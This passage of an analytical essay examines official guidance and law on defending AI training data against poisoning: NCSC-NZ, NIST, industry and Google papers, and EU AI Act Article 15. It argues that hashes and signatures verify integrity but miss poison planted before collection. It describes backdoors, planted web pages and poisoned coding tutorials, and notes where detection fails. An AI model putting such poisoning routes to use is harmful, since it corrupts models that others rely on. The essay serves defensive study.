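Web crawls have "no original curated views to which cryptographic hashes can be attached", so the agencies recommend checking whether sites agree instead. They also make each organization responsible for keeping malicious material out of its data. They say an organization without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented".

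The agencies don't describe what that infrastructure would have to do. Signatures from website owners would not be enough, because an attacker can sign poisoned pages. It is also unclear how much checking is enough for an organization that does have the resources. The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods.

The table sorts their main recommendations by the guarantee each one supports.

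| Recommendation | Guarantee it supports | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Discard downloads that don't match the curator's hash | Integrity | Poison that the curator hashed |
| Store data in a signed, append-only database and check it before each training run | Integrity | Poison already in the data on arrival |
| Track provenance and use content credentials | Neither by itself, but they help with both | Poison with an accurate history |
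| Screen data for malicious or unusual items before storing it | Trustworthiness | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Randomize snapshots or delay their release | Trustworthiness, by giving moderators time | Edits that moderators don't recognize as malicious |
| Accept only what many websites agree on | Trustworthiness | Poison from one owner with many sites |
| Combine the answers of several models | Trustworthiness, by limiting the effect of poison | Poison that reaches most of the models |

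The agencies also suggest a way to distinguish poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs that makes a model less accurate over time. They consider an attack more likely if performance changes abruptly. This test may expose a crude attack, but a backdoor usually leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged.

Their general advice on third-party data is less precise. They require that the data not be compromised when it arrives, which concerns trustworthiness, and that nobody be able to compromise it afterwards, which concerns integrity. They conclude from both requirements that curators and users should follow best practices for signatures, integrity and provenance, but those practices are enough only for the second. They fill this gap a few paragraphs later by advising users to check the dataset for malicious material before signing it, which means the signature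 protects a version that somebody has reviewed.

The agencies also treat content credentials unevenly. They first repeat a statement from earlier guidance that credentials alone don't show whether content is true, but later list credentials and provenance tracking among the ways to help ensure that "only accurate and reliable data is used". Because the same list includes fact-checking and comparison with other sources, the fairest reading is that credentials show a fact-checker where the material came from. The agencies also list "integrity checks" as a way to detect poisoned examples, but these checks detect them only if someone altered the examples after the reference moment.

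### What a supplier's certificate promises

The agencies advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's datasets and models are "free from known compromised data". Because of the word "known", the certificate covers only poisoned documents that the supplier has identified, but the buyer needs a dataset with no poisoned documents at all.

Suppose a dataset contains 500 poisoned documents. The supplier detects and removes half of them, then signs the certificate. The certificate is accurate, but 250 poisoned documents remain, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. A supplier who never looked for poison could also honestly sign the same certificate with all 500 documents still in place.

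The agencies don't specify who has to know about the compromised data. If only the supplier's own knowledge counts, the supplier has an incentive not to check its data. If public knowledge counts too, the supplier must at least remove sources that investigators have already exposed, such as the Pravda network. The second reading is more useful to buyers, who could write it into the contract along with a duty to report any poisoned data the supplier discovers later. Under either reading, the buyer can hold the supplier responsible for a knowingly false statement.

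The agencies ask more of curators, who should certify that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. No one can establish this for billions of web pages, so the agencies ask curators to certify it to the best of their ability, which makes the certificate mainly a promise of effort. For an index dataset, the certificate also covers only the content that the curator saw, so users need the curator's hashes to know that it applies to the files they downloaded.

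A buyer would learn more from another of the agencies' suggestions, that curators and model providers describe their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A supplier might report, for example, that its filter caught 480 of 500 poisoned documents planted as a test. The buyer would then know the filter's catch rate, but only for the kinds of poison in the test.

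A buyer who asks for "certified data" should also specify which kind of certificate they need. In their storage advice, the agencies tell developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run and to stop if the check fails. That certificate is part of a cryptographic check for later changes and doesn't record anyone's opinion of the data.

### Explicit warnings about the limits of hashes

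*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a supply-chain risk guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), gives the plainest official warning that hashes and signatures verify only "integrity against the source" and don't cover changes made before publication. NCSC-NZ released the guide in March 2026 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It revises the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025).

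They then suggest that better provenance will fill this gap. They write that methods now in development will show every change to a dataset since its creation, so users can identify poisoned data early. Such a record could expose an employee who changes labels after collection but before the curator signs the dataset, but it would not expose the attacker's programming tutorials, because they never changed.

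The guide defines poisoning as "malicious modifications to data", which makes it easy to overlook data that was malicious from the start. But the agencies also warn that poison is hard to detect in data "already compromised at the source", and much of their other advice applies to such data. They recommend keeping external data on isolated systems until automated tests have scanned it for poison, filtering it before use, and choosing reputable suppliers. Where the risk justifies the cost, they suggest training several models on different datasets and investigating any whose outputs differ from the rest. That comparison would reveal a backdoor only if the test inputs happened to include the trigger.

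NCSC-NZ and its partners also state that adversaries are already poisoning training data, and they cite the 2025 joint guidance as confirmation. That guidance calls poisoning a viable threat but describes no actual case.

NIST's attack taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, separates the two guarantees well in most places. Vassilev and colleagues define an attacker's control over training data as the ability to insert or modify examples, which covers planted pages. They describe checking downloads against published hashes as "a basic integrity check" against hijacked domains. They treat filtering as a separate measure and warn that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. They also sensibly have developers remove suspected poison before using cryptography to assure later users of the data's origin and integrity.

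The distinction is less clear in their advice on targeted poisoning, which changes a model's response to a few chosen inputs. They list access controls, data sanitization, and provenance and integrity attestation without explaining what each contributes. They probably mean these measures to work together, since they say only that the list can reduce "some of the risks" of an attack they consider notoriously hard to stop.

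The taxonomy also includes a fallback that requires neither guarantee. Developers can treat the model as untrusted and design the application so that malicious output does little damage. For example, a company using a coding assistant could have a person review every login routine before release. The reviewer might catch the broken routine even if nobody had detected the poisoned tutorials.

### Provenance as a general remedy

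The mismatch between threat and defense is greatest in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). The coalition, an industry group, describes attackers who post malicious pages and wait for crawlers to collect them, then names provenance as one of the most effective defenses against data poisoning. But an accurate provenance record for such a page would give its real address and crawl date, neither of which would necessarily look suspicious.

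In a summary table, the coalition defines poisoning as "deliberate modification of training data" and recommends provenance, access controls and integrity verification. These remedies suit that definition, but the definition leaves out the planted pages the coalition described earlier.

Provenance can still help with planted pages by letting a developer favor some sources over others. The coalition gives an example in which 80% of the training data comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. A developer who put unfamiliar websites in the smallest group would reduce the number of poisoned pages the model trains on without having to identify them. The coalition also recommends data validation and anomaly detection for organizations that adopt existing models, so its advice does not rest on provenance alone.

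Chaudhuri and colleagues make a similarly broad claim in Google's white paper, writing that signatures and provenance can mitigate poisoning for "models as well as some datasets". Just before this, they describe an attacker who retrains a copy of a model on harmful data and an insider who overwrites part of a model. Signatures can help against both, because each attack changes a finished model. By "some datasets" they mean stable, numbered releases, not continuously growing records such as search logs. For poison in data from outside the company, they recommend cleaning the data early.

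They also say that signing datasets would "reduce the opportunity window" for poisoning. This is true of later tampering, because a signature shortens the time in which someone can alter the data unnoticed.

The paper also claims that SLSA and Google's internal controls on which programs may run address nearly every risk it describes, and that a catalog of data and models addresses the rest. This is harder to defend, because the first risk it identifies is that someone could poison data before or during its collection. A catalog can show where a poisoned dataset came from and which models used it, but not that it was poisoned. However, a footnote excludes the quality of a model's behavior from the paper's scope, and the paper elsewhere recommends data cleaning.

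A shorter version for Google Cloud's readers omits these qualifications. In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025) writes that provenance can help mitigate "risks, such as data poisoning and model tampering", but does not mention early data cleaning. His example suggests a narrower claim, that developers can use provenance to find models that may have inherited known errors.

### The EU AI Act

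Unlike these guides, the EU AI Act is binding law. Article 15(5), reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical safeguards must include ways to prevent, detect and deal with data poisoning, which the article describes as attempts to "manipulate the training data set".

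This wording is more naturally read as covering an attacker who poisons their own website, because the article concerns attempts to alter an AI system, and owning a website doesn't give anyone permission to do that. A company might still argue that the attacker is authorized, since the owner of a page is authorized to write anything on it. Sandhu raised the same difficulty with definitions of integrity that mention only authorization.

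The phrase "manipulate the training data set" can also be read narrowly, to cover only changes to an existing dataset, or broadly, to include planting pages for a crawler to collect. The broad reading fits the article's purpose better, because the system is equally compromised either way. It also agrees with NIST's definition of data poisoning, under which an attacker must control part of the data but need not alter any.

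The article does not name hashes, signatures, filtering or any other technique. A company that relied only on hashes could not detect poison added before the crawl. It would have to argue that detection was not "appropriate" for its system, which would be difficult if the training data came from an unreviewed web crawl.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these requirements take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement. They take effect on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant trained on the poisoned tutorials would probably fall outside this article, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.
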